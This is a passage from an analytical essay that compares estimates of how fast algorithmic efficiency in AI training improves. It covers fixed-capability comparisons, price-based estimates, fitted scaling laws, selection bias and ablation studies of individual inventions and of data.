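| 6 months | 12× |
| 1 year | 6× |
| 2 years | 4.2× |
| 5 years | 3.4× |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 imply a rate of $5^{12}$ a year because they are only one month apart. The fivefold ratio between them mostly reflects differences between the two companies rather than progress made in that month, but the method treats it as change over time. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers already had. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

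Scher's main analysis left out Grok 4 because its compute estimate was too uncertain. When he included models with uncertain estimates, the line for a score of 50 started with Grok 4 and gave a rate of $2.65 \times 10^{16}$ a year, based on three models released within about two months. The 30,000× rate in his main results arose in a similar way. That line starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Without Grok 3, the rate is still over 3,000×, but the whole line covers less than seven months.

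Hernandez and Brown encountered the same problem in 2020. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 and matched the original's skill two months later with a fifth of the compute, an annualised gain of more than 15,000×. They warned against comparing this rate with that of a whole field, because it came from one group improving its own system over a short period. The original system had also needed some of its compute because the game was updated during training.

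Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests treating such cases as outliers and looking at the median across levels, though its author says that having to do so lowers his trust in the method. A median reduces the effect of a few extreme lines, but it doesn't help if most of the lines are short, and eight of the twelve in Scher's table cover about a year or less.

### Prices as a stand-in for compute

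Developers can keep their training compute secret, but they have to tell customers what their models cost to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used this to estimate efficiency from prices. They first released the paper in November 2025. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

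$$\ln P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{S}{1-S} + \beta_2 t,$$

where $P$ is the cost of running the benchmark, $S$ is the score as a fraction and $t$ is the date in years. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. In the main analysis they kept only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score.

The cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, which consists of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Repeating the fit with only open-weight models, to remove the effect of competition, gave 4.6× and 4.7×. Any company can host these models, so hosts presumably can't charge much more than their costs. Assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year, dividing by $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ left 3.2× and 3.3×, with 90% intervals of 1.5× to 6.8× and 1.4× to 7.9×, respectively.

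The hardware adjustment may be slightly off. Byrnes gives Epoch's hardware trend as a 30% yearly increase in operations per dollar, and dividing by 1.3 would raise the GPQA figure to 3.5×. The choice of models matters much more. With all open-weight models included instead of only the record-setters, the hardware-adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85×, meaning costs rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers of the other models were optimising for other things, such as speed. That's plausible, but it means the 3× applies to the best-value open models, not to open models in general.

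They also compare their result with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that gain took two years, it is about 1.8× a year, which supports a somewhat lower rate than theirs.

Even if this estimate were exact, it would measure the cost of running models, which longer training or distillation can reduce without any fall in training compute. The rate of decline also varies with capability, from 31× a year in the highest range of GPQA scores to 1.7× in the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available models rose by 3× to 18× a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

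Dollar figures for training avoid the confusion with running costs, but they still combine algorithmic progress with cheaper hardware and better use of it. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy fell tenfold in about four years. In a public competition that started in 2017, the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy fell by a factor of 184, partly because of cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of them. Byrnes gives the more recent example of nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold fall. Removing that factor lowers the rate of decline from 2.5× to 1.9× a year. Some of the remaining decline comes from better use of the chips,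 which a count of operations would leave out.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress. It gives half the weight to the price-based estimate and a sixth to each of the other three, because it treats inference efficiency as the ideal measure for its purpose. The price-based estimate deserves much less weight when the aim is to measure the compute needed to train a model.

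## Fitting a scaling law that improves with time

Comparing models at a fixed level of capability leaves out most of the data, because few models perform equally well. Researchers can instead fit one formula to all the models that predicts performance from the release date and the resources the developer used. The effect of the release date, converted into compute, is the rate of algorithmic progress. A small model from 2015 and a large one from 2022 then both contribute to the estimate, even if no other model in the dataset performed like either of them. But the estimate depends on the choice of formula and on whether researchers can separate the effects of better methods and more compute, which were increasing at the same time.

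### Image classifiers

The approach started with image classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the training compute, training data, date and ImageNet accuracy of 124 models. Their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data, so a shortage of either keeps accuracy down. The input to the compute curve is

$$x = a_0 + a_{\text{year}}\,t + a_{\text{compute}} \ln C,$$

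where $C$ is training compute and $t$ is the number of years since 2012. One year of progress raises $x$ by $a_{\text{year}}$. Multiplying compute by $e^{a_{\text{year}}/a_{\text{compute}}}$ has the same effect. The fitted values were 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of progress was worth about as much as 2.8 times the compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the uncertainty in this result by bootstrapping. They randomly resampled the dataset 100 times, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitted the formula each time. The mean halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to 2.5× per year, with a range of 1.4× to 10×.

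Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu partly attribute the difference to Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy target, because harder targets make old methods look worse. In their own estimates, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%. But Hernandez and Brown's target was AlexNet's accuracy, which is about 63% on this measure. At that level the estimates still imply a halving time of less than eight months, so the choice of target doesn't seem to explain the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that retrained old networks benefit from modern software libraries. That isn't very convincing either, because both studies mainly counted operations, and a faster library mostly does the same operations in less time.

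The formula assumes a constant rate of progress because Erdil and Besiroglu had too few early models to estimate each year separately. They warn readers not to conclude that progress was constant.

### The augmented scaling law

Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2024. They started from the scaling law in which loss falls as the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ increase. They then replaced both quantities with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with time:

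$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}.$$

A model with 1 billion parameters in a later year thus counts as a larger model from the reference year. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\, e^{-\alpha g_N t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\, e^{-\beta g_D t}.$$

The main version has no constant for irreducible loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate one.

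The halving time follows in three steps:

1. The fit gives the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the two time coefficients, $\alpha g_N$ and $\beta g_D$. Dividing each time coefficient by its exponent gives $g_N$ and $g_D$.
2. After one year, a developer can use a model smaller by a factor of $e^{g_N}$ and a training text shorter by a factor of $e^{g_D}$, and still get the same loss.
3. Since compute is about $6ND$, it falls by a factor of $e^{g_N + g_D}$ a year, and the halving time in years is

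$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D}.$$

With the published coefficients,

$$g_N = \frac{0.004}{0.068} \approx 0.06, \qquad g_D = \frac{0.036}{0.040} = 0.90.$$

The sum is 0.96, so compute requirements fall by a factor of 2.6 a year and halve every 8.7 months. This is close to the published figure of 8.4 months, which is the median over the bootstrapped fits.

The data don't establish how much of the progress came from needing less text and how much from needing fewer parameters. Taken literally, these coefficients mean that nearly all of it came from needing less text, but neither time coefficient differs from zero at the 5% significance level. The two are negatively correlated across the bootstrapped fits, so when one is high the other tends to be low, and their combined effect on compute is much better determined than either part. In his later essay for Epoch AI, Ho says that small changes to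 the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters instead.

### The data behind the 8.4 months

The dataset contains more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. The first two are collections of Wikipedia articles, and the third is an older standard collection of English text. The data came from about 200 papers, plus 25 models that Ho and colleagues evaluated themselves. About 231 models had all the necessary information. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed roughly 50 of these. It also left out distilled models and models that looked up text in a database while answering.

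Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the rest and predicting the missing result. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the omitted results. Versions in which the exponents changed over time explained 88–91%, so the data can't establish whether progress shifts the scaling curve sideways, as the preferred formula assumes, or also changes its slope.

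They also varied the analysis in other ways:

| Version of the analysis | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7× |
| Ten best formulas, pooled | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 2.9× |
| With irreducible loss | 8.8 (4.2–18.7) | 2.6× |
| Adjusting for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0–17.1) | 2.8× |
| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 (2.9–13.8) | 2.8× |
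| Counting repeated passes through the data, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 (4.8–16.9) | 2.5× |
| Counting repeated passes, dropping models where unknown | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 11× |

Most of these changes make little difference. The last one drops about 90 models and raises the yearly factor from 2.7× to 11×. Ho and colleagues call the results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap, but the central estimate depends a good deal on which models stay in the dataset.

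Changes in how researchers tested models may also have affected the estimate. One year of algorithmic progress in the fit lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching from whole words to word fragments lowered it by about 30% in one older model, or about three years of progress. Ho and colleagues argue that testing methods can't plausibly have changed enough each year to produce the whole trend. That seems right, and adjusting for vocabulary size barely changed their estimate, but a few one-off changes in the middle of the period could still explain part of the trend. Longer context (how much preceding text a model can use to predict the next token) also lowers loss. They estimate roughly that this effect was 10–60% as large as that of algorithmic progress, though it could reasonably count as progress, since better algorithms made longer contexts practical.

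Ho and colleagues published a version with different numbers at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. Their preferred formula now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the different formulas gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. In the abstract, they round this to "approximately every 8 months" and give an interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year, though they are sceptical of the very fast end.

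In the 2026 essay, Ho keeps the central estimate at 3× a year and uses the wide interval, which he says reflects updated data. He also reports that Parker Whitfill, an economist who has criticised the method on other grounds, found an error in the study's code, but Ho says it "didn't change the numbers very much". People who cite the study as "3× a year" often leave out the interval. Over five years, compute requirements fall about eightfold at 1.5× a year and about a billionfold at 64×.

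### How much of the improvement came from algorithms

Researchers can also use a fitted formula to divide past improvement between algorithms and compute. The split depends on whether they start with an old model and add compute first or update the algorithms first. Both studies averaged the results over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value.

For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25–70% of the gain in accuracy to algorithms, depending on which two models they compared. For language models, Ho and colleagues attributed 5–40% of the gain in performance to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. These shares are compatible with fast algorithmic progress, because compute grew even faster. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000×, while compute grew roughly a millionfold.

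Ho and colleagues don't rely much on the extrapolated 22,000× gain. They didn't directly observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their dataset, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for such a comparison.

### Using the capabilities index instead of loss

Loss on Wikipedia articles says little about post-training, and the 2024 dataset ends in 2023. In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a similar model to the capability scores that underlie the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability $S$ depends on its training compute $F$ as

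$$S = k \ln F + b.$$

The slope $k$ measures how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes $k$ hard to estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues got around this by looking within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, $b$ rose by 0.297 units a year, which gives

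$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6\times \text{ a year}.$$

Because $k$ is in the exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The slopes of 0.18 for LLaMA and 0.20 for Llama 2 imply 5× and 4× a year, while the slope of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 implies 20×. With a lower slope, extra compute explains less of the improvement, so more of that improvement counts as algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With the uncertainty for each family included, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year.

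They tried other methods on much the same data. An ordinary least squares regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×). Their check at fixed levels of capability gave a median of about 10×. Estimating $k$ from all models with known compute, ignoring family and date, gave only 2.7× (interval 1.1× to 6.5×). This estimate is probably too low, because the method counts gains from better algorithms as gains from compute.

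One set of capability scores can yield estimates of algorithmic progress from about 3× to 20× a year, depending mostly on how the analyst estimates the effect of compute. The within-family method deals with this problem most directly, but its estimate is based on twelve models from one company.

### When compute and algorithm quality go together

All these methods require an estimate of the effect of compute, and most get it by comparing developers who used different amounts. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use, and may choose differently depending on how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms also use more compute, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the benefit of their algorithms, an error economists call selection bias.

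A simplified version of his argument shows the size of the effect. Let $c$ be the logarithm of a model's training compute and $q$ the logarithm of its algorithmic efficiency. On average, $c$ grows by $m$ a year and $q$ by $g$ a year, so $g$ is the true rate of progress. Within any one year, suppose that each extra unit of $c$ goes with $\lambda$ extra units of $q$:

$$q = g t + \lambda (c - m t).$$

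Performance depends on effective compute, whose logarithm is

$$c + q = (1 + \lambda)\,c + (g - \lambda m)\,t.$$

An analyst who can observe only performance, compute and dates will find that performance rises with $c$ in proportion to $1+\lambda$, and with $t$ in proportion to $g - \lambda m$. The analyst assumes that the first of these is the effect of compute alone, and divides by it to convert time into compute. The estimated rate is therefore

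$$\hat{g} = \frac{g - \lambda m}{1 + \lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, the estimate is correct. Suppose that true progress is 3× a year and compute grows 4× a year. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a developer who uses ten times that year's average compute also has algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient, and the estimate is 2.0× a year. With $\lambda = -0.2$, developers who use more compute have less efficient algorithms, and the estimate is 5.6× a year. More data would not correct either estimate, because the formula describes what the fit converges to in a very large sample.

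Whitfill proves the same relationship for a model in which loss depends only on the amount of training data. The estimate is too low if better algorithms tend to be used with more data, and too high if they tend to be used with less. He thinks it is hard to know which is the case. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a developer with much better algorithms may be able to release the best model with less data than its competitors, and so have little reason to use more.

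He estimated the size of the effect by running simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues. He set the true exponential growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year, or about 1.6× a year. The average estimate was 16.5% (1.2×) when the correlation between algorithm quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% (2.5×) when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ in quality.

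Experiments also provide some evidence on the direction of the bias. Researchers who trained models of different sizes with the same algorithm found that the exponent on data, $\beta$, was around 0.37. Since the algorithm was fixed, selection could not affect this value. Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from their mixed dataset. If the exponent should be nine times larger and the time coefficient is correct, then the estimated growth rate of efficiency is nine times too high, and 2.7× a year becomes about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection.

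His own equations give a further reason to doubt the factor of nine. For selection to reduce the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, $\lambda$ would have to be about −0.89, and selection that strong would also distort the time coefficient. Putting the estimated rate of 0.90 for data efficiency into the formula and solving for the true rate gives

$$g = 0.10 - 0.89\,m.$$

This is negative if training datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, so algorithms would have had to get worse. Selection may explain some of the difference between the exponents, but it can't plausibly explain all of it.

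Ho and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, where their curve and the experimental one have similar slopes. Leaving out irreducible loss could also make the exponent smaller, but they doubt this explanation because including a constant for it hardly changed their exponents. Even if it did, the time coefficient would shrink in about the same proportion, so the estimated rate wouldn't change much.

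The direction of the bias may differ between datasets. The 2012–2023 data combine small academic models with large ones from companies, which often had better methods as well as more compute, so the estimate might be too low. Among recent models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 appear to have been trained with a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, which would make estimates too high. A negative $\lambda$ would also help explain why Ho, Denain and colleagues got 20× a year from least squares but 6× from the Llama families, though the intervals overlap too much for this to be strong evidence.

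Whitfill suggests that researchers either run experiments in which they assign the compute or the algorithm at random, or find something that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A sudden shortage of chips might qualify, but it would probably also push developers to look for more efficient algorithms. Estimating the effect of compute within a family of models also avoids much of the bias, but public data cover few families.

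### Agreement between estimates

Ho accepts the criticism, and in his essay for Epoch AI he calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks there is a decent case that efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different approaches all give fast rates and he doubts this is a coincidence. He also gives an example that doesn't require a fit to hundreds of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with about the same training compute. He estimates a rate of 2–5× a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models.

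The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu also co-wrote the 2024 language-model study, and Ho led both that study and the 2025 one. Scher, who found a median of 16× a year, took his compute figures from Epoch's database, as did Ho, Denain and colleagues. The main fits all assume that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. An error in the shared data or in that assumption could bias several estimates in the same direction. Ho says that the fitted models and the comparisons at fixed capability mostly have similar weaknesses.

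His essay lists another fitted estimate, 3× a year with an interval of 2× to 40×, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The table collects the main estimates. Ranges are 95% intervals unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Coverage | Method | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Retraining to a fixed accuracy | 1.7× |
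| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | Fitted curve | 2.5× (1.4–10×) |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | Fitted scaling law | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, published version | Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | Several fitted scaling laws, pooled | 3× (1.5–64×; 90% interval in the abstract) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models, mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 3× (2–40×) |
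| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models, mostly pretraining | Compute slope from Llama families | 6× (1–50× across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Same | Least squares on compute and date | 20× (7–40×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Same | Fixed capability | 10× (2–400× across levels) |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed capability | 16× median; 20× overall judgement (80% interval 2–200×) |
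| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | Prices adjusted for hardware | About 3× |
| Amodei | Compute multipliers at Anthropic | Informal guess | About 4× |

The highest central estimates come from recent models and benchmark scores, and the lowest from older models and image classifiers. Progress may have accelerated, but the recent estimates also include some gains from post-training, often without counting the compute it used. Ho's 2026 best guess, which also covers post-training, is 10× a year (80% interval 2–50×). This is well above his 2024 estimate, though he says the numbers might change from one day to the next.

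## Checking whether the gains depend on scale, data or the choice of baseline

A fitted rate doesn't show which inventions produced the progress. One way to check it is to list the known inventions, measure how much compute each one saves, and see whether the combined savings roughly match the total the rate implies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language-model pretraining in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' fitted trend, a gain they date to 2012–2023.

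### Removing one invention at a time

In an ablation, a researcher replaces one component of a modern model with an older equivalent, retrains the model and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models.

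| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer way of encoding word positions (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Normalising signals before each block of the network, not after it | 1.87× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |
| Newer optimiser, the rule for updating parameters (AdamW for SGD) | 1.67× |

Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the first four components at once, they measured an efficiency loss of 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× expected from multiplying the individual results. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. They measured a gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplication.

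Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each contributed. A modern car with a Model T engine, for example, might run worse than the Model T did. The measured figures are also fairly rough. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted ones would have given 2.7× for the four components and 5.9× for the whole change from the LSTM.

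A badly tuned baseline can also inflate a gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten optimisers that compete with AdamW, several of which had published speedups of 2×. Many earlier comparisons had used a training recipe from GPT-3 as the baseline, and just adjusting its learning rate made a small model train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, no optimiser's speedup exceeded 1.4×, and the best optimisers' speedup fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Multiplying the published speedups and applying the result to a large model would therefore greatly overestimate the gain.

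Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from the literature for inventions they had not tested. These were 3× for better datasets, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few for each token. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which is too small by a factor of 290.

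### Gains that grow with compute

The ablations all took place at tiny scale, so one possible explanation is that some inventions save more compute in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest runs used somewhere around $10^{17}$ FLOP. They took the irreducible loss to be 1.9 and fitted the best results from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards:

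$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute $C$. The ratio between them is proportional to

$$C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39},$$

so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at 7.9× for a fairly high loss and 29× for a lower one, and they extrapolate it to 77× at the compute levels of 2017.

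They found little sign that the gains from the smaller inventions depend on scale. The Transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, which they treat as effectively equal to 0.093. That seems fair at the scale they tested, but the difference, if taken literally, would add a factor of about 1.7 over another five orders of magnitude.

The second scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from a correction to how developers divided their compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any additional compute for a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should enlarge the model and the training text in equal proportion. The gain from this switch, often called Chinchilla rebalancing after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, grows with the size of the training run. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues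 derive implies a gain of about 1.2× at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 18× at $10^{24}$. It assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice and then switched to the 2022 advice, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both gains to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they use as the typical compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to Transformers gives a gain of 352×, rebalancing 3.7×, and everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts designs, 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. Because gains multiply, they calculate each invention's share from logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, they think the whole gain might be only 20×.

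### How a steeper curve can look like steady invention

Suppose a new design appears in 2018, when the largest training runs use $10^{20}$ FLOP. At this scale it is 10 times as efficient as the old design, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The compute used in the largest runs grows tenfold every two years, and nobody invents anything else.

By 2024 the largest runs use $10^{23}$ FLOP and the new design's advantage is 80×. An analyst who estimates how much more compute the old design would have needed to match each year's best model gets 10× in 2018, 20× in 2020, 40× in 2022 and 80× in 2024, which looks like steady progress of 1.4× a year. On a graph of capability against compute, the two designs are straight lines that diverge as compute increases. Each new model is further along the upper line, where the horizontal gap to the lower line is wider, but the upper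 line hasn't moved since 2018.

A second analyst compares each model with the 2018 design and finds no progress. Both calculations are correct. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on growing budgets. These models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, assuming it doesn't depend on scale, so the annual rate relative to ordinary Transformers is zero. An accurate rate of progress relative to an old baseline therefore doesn't imply that anyone is improving on current methods.

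The compute level is also part of the baseline. In Forethought's notes, which use figures from an earlier version of the paper, the efficiency gain is 21,400× if compute budgets grow as they actually did and 155× if compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Forethought spreads the 155× over 2017–2025, or about 1.9× a year. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads it over 2012–2023 and gets 1.58× a year. Most of that gain came from one change of architecture, so neither rate describes a typical year.

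It is less clear that the fit by Ho and colleagues has this problem. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that their data include many models of different sizes from after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle show no progress. But compute rose over time, and their preferred formula gives LSTMs and Transformers the same exponents. If those exponents are too small for Transformers, the time coefficient will include some of the benefit of using more compute. Versions of the formula with changing exponents fitted about equally well, so the original data can't show whether this happened.

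### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

Gundlach and colleagues apply the results to a 2023 compute budget about 100,000 times larger than that of the largest experimental runs, so a small error in the exponents has a large effect on the total gain. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is less sensitive to the exponents than the total is.

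The total has also changed between versions of the paper. A commenter on an essay about training data quotes 6,930× from an earlier version for the same comparison with Ho and colleagues, about twice the current figure. The earlier version's 21,400× extends to 2025, so it isn't directly comparable with their 22,000×, although the two numbers are close.

LSTM tuning is another weak point. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They chose learning rates separately for each design and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones, but they accept that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. However, they used passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the Transformer's advantage on longer text. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found steeper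 scaling for Transformers in speech modelling, which gives some independent support for the direction of the effect.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that algorithmic progress favours large scales. That claim is too strong for experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range tested, and moderate evidence that it keeps growing for several more orders of magnitude.

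The list of inventions is also incomplete. It stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Gundlach and colleagues take their estimate of the gain from better data from other people's work and don't include it in the 3,360×. Gundlach later compared the paper's results with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. At the speedrun's average pace, the gain over 2019–2023 would be 6.77×, compared with the 2.85× predicted from the paper's inventions. He thinks some of the difference comes from tricks that work only at small scale or on that contest, but that the paper probably also missed some inventions.

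The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage of these designs grows with compute. They predicted a gain of over 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its expert networks at a time. They then trained such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters, and it matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the reconstruction to nearly 12,000×, but it would also credit developers in 2023 with a design from 2025.

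The optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage in larger models. A reconstruction that treated this advantage as constant would overestimate how much they contributed to progress.

### The case that most of the progress is better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that the largest part of the residual comes from better training data, rather than from steeper curves or many small inventions. His main example is Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. He considers its architecture and training setup practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. He attributes nearly all the difference to a larger training set that is much closer to the benchmark tasks.

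Millidge says that Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares them to two children of equal ability, one of whom has spent years preparing for the exam. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of about 1 billion dollars, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. This spending is evidence that the laboratories value data highly, but we can't tell from it how much compute the data save.

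As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 dataset gave a 12.0× gain, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7× gain.

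The two gains multiply to 44×, but changing both together gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because a model that adds a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in benchmark scores need not multiply in compute, and here the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains.

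Their result is the most direct support for Millidge, but the experiment favours data in two ways. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful data selection. And some of the newer datasets are better because of filters designed to raise benchmark scores. Patel and Han add that many improvements to model designs matter because they make very large runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP can't measure.

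The benefit of filtering may even reverse at larger scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as was useful. Filtering helped the smallest models. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss, since filtering had removed text that a large model could still learn from. They predict that an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat one standard filtered version at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest training run with a public estimate. Filtering would therefore still help today, but extrapolating a data gain from small models to frontier models would probably overstate it.

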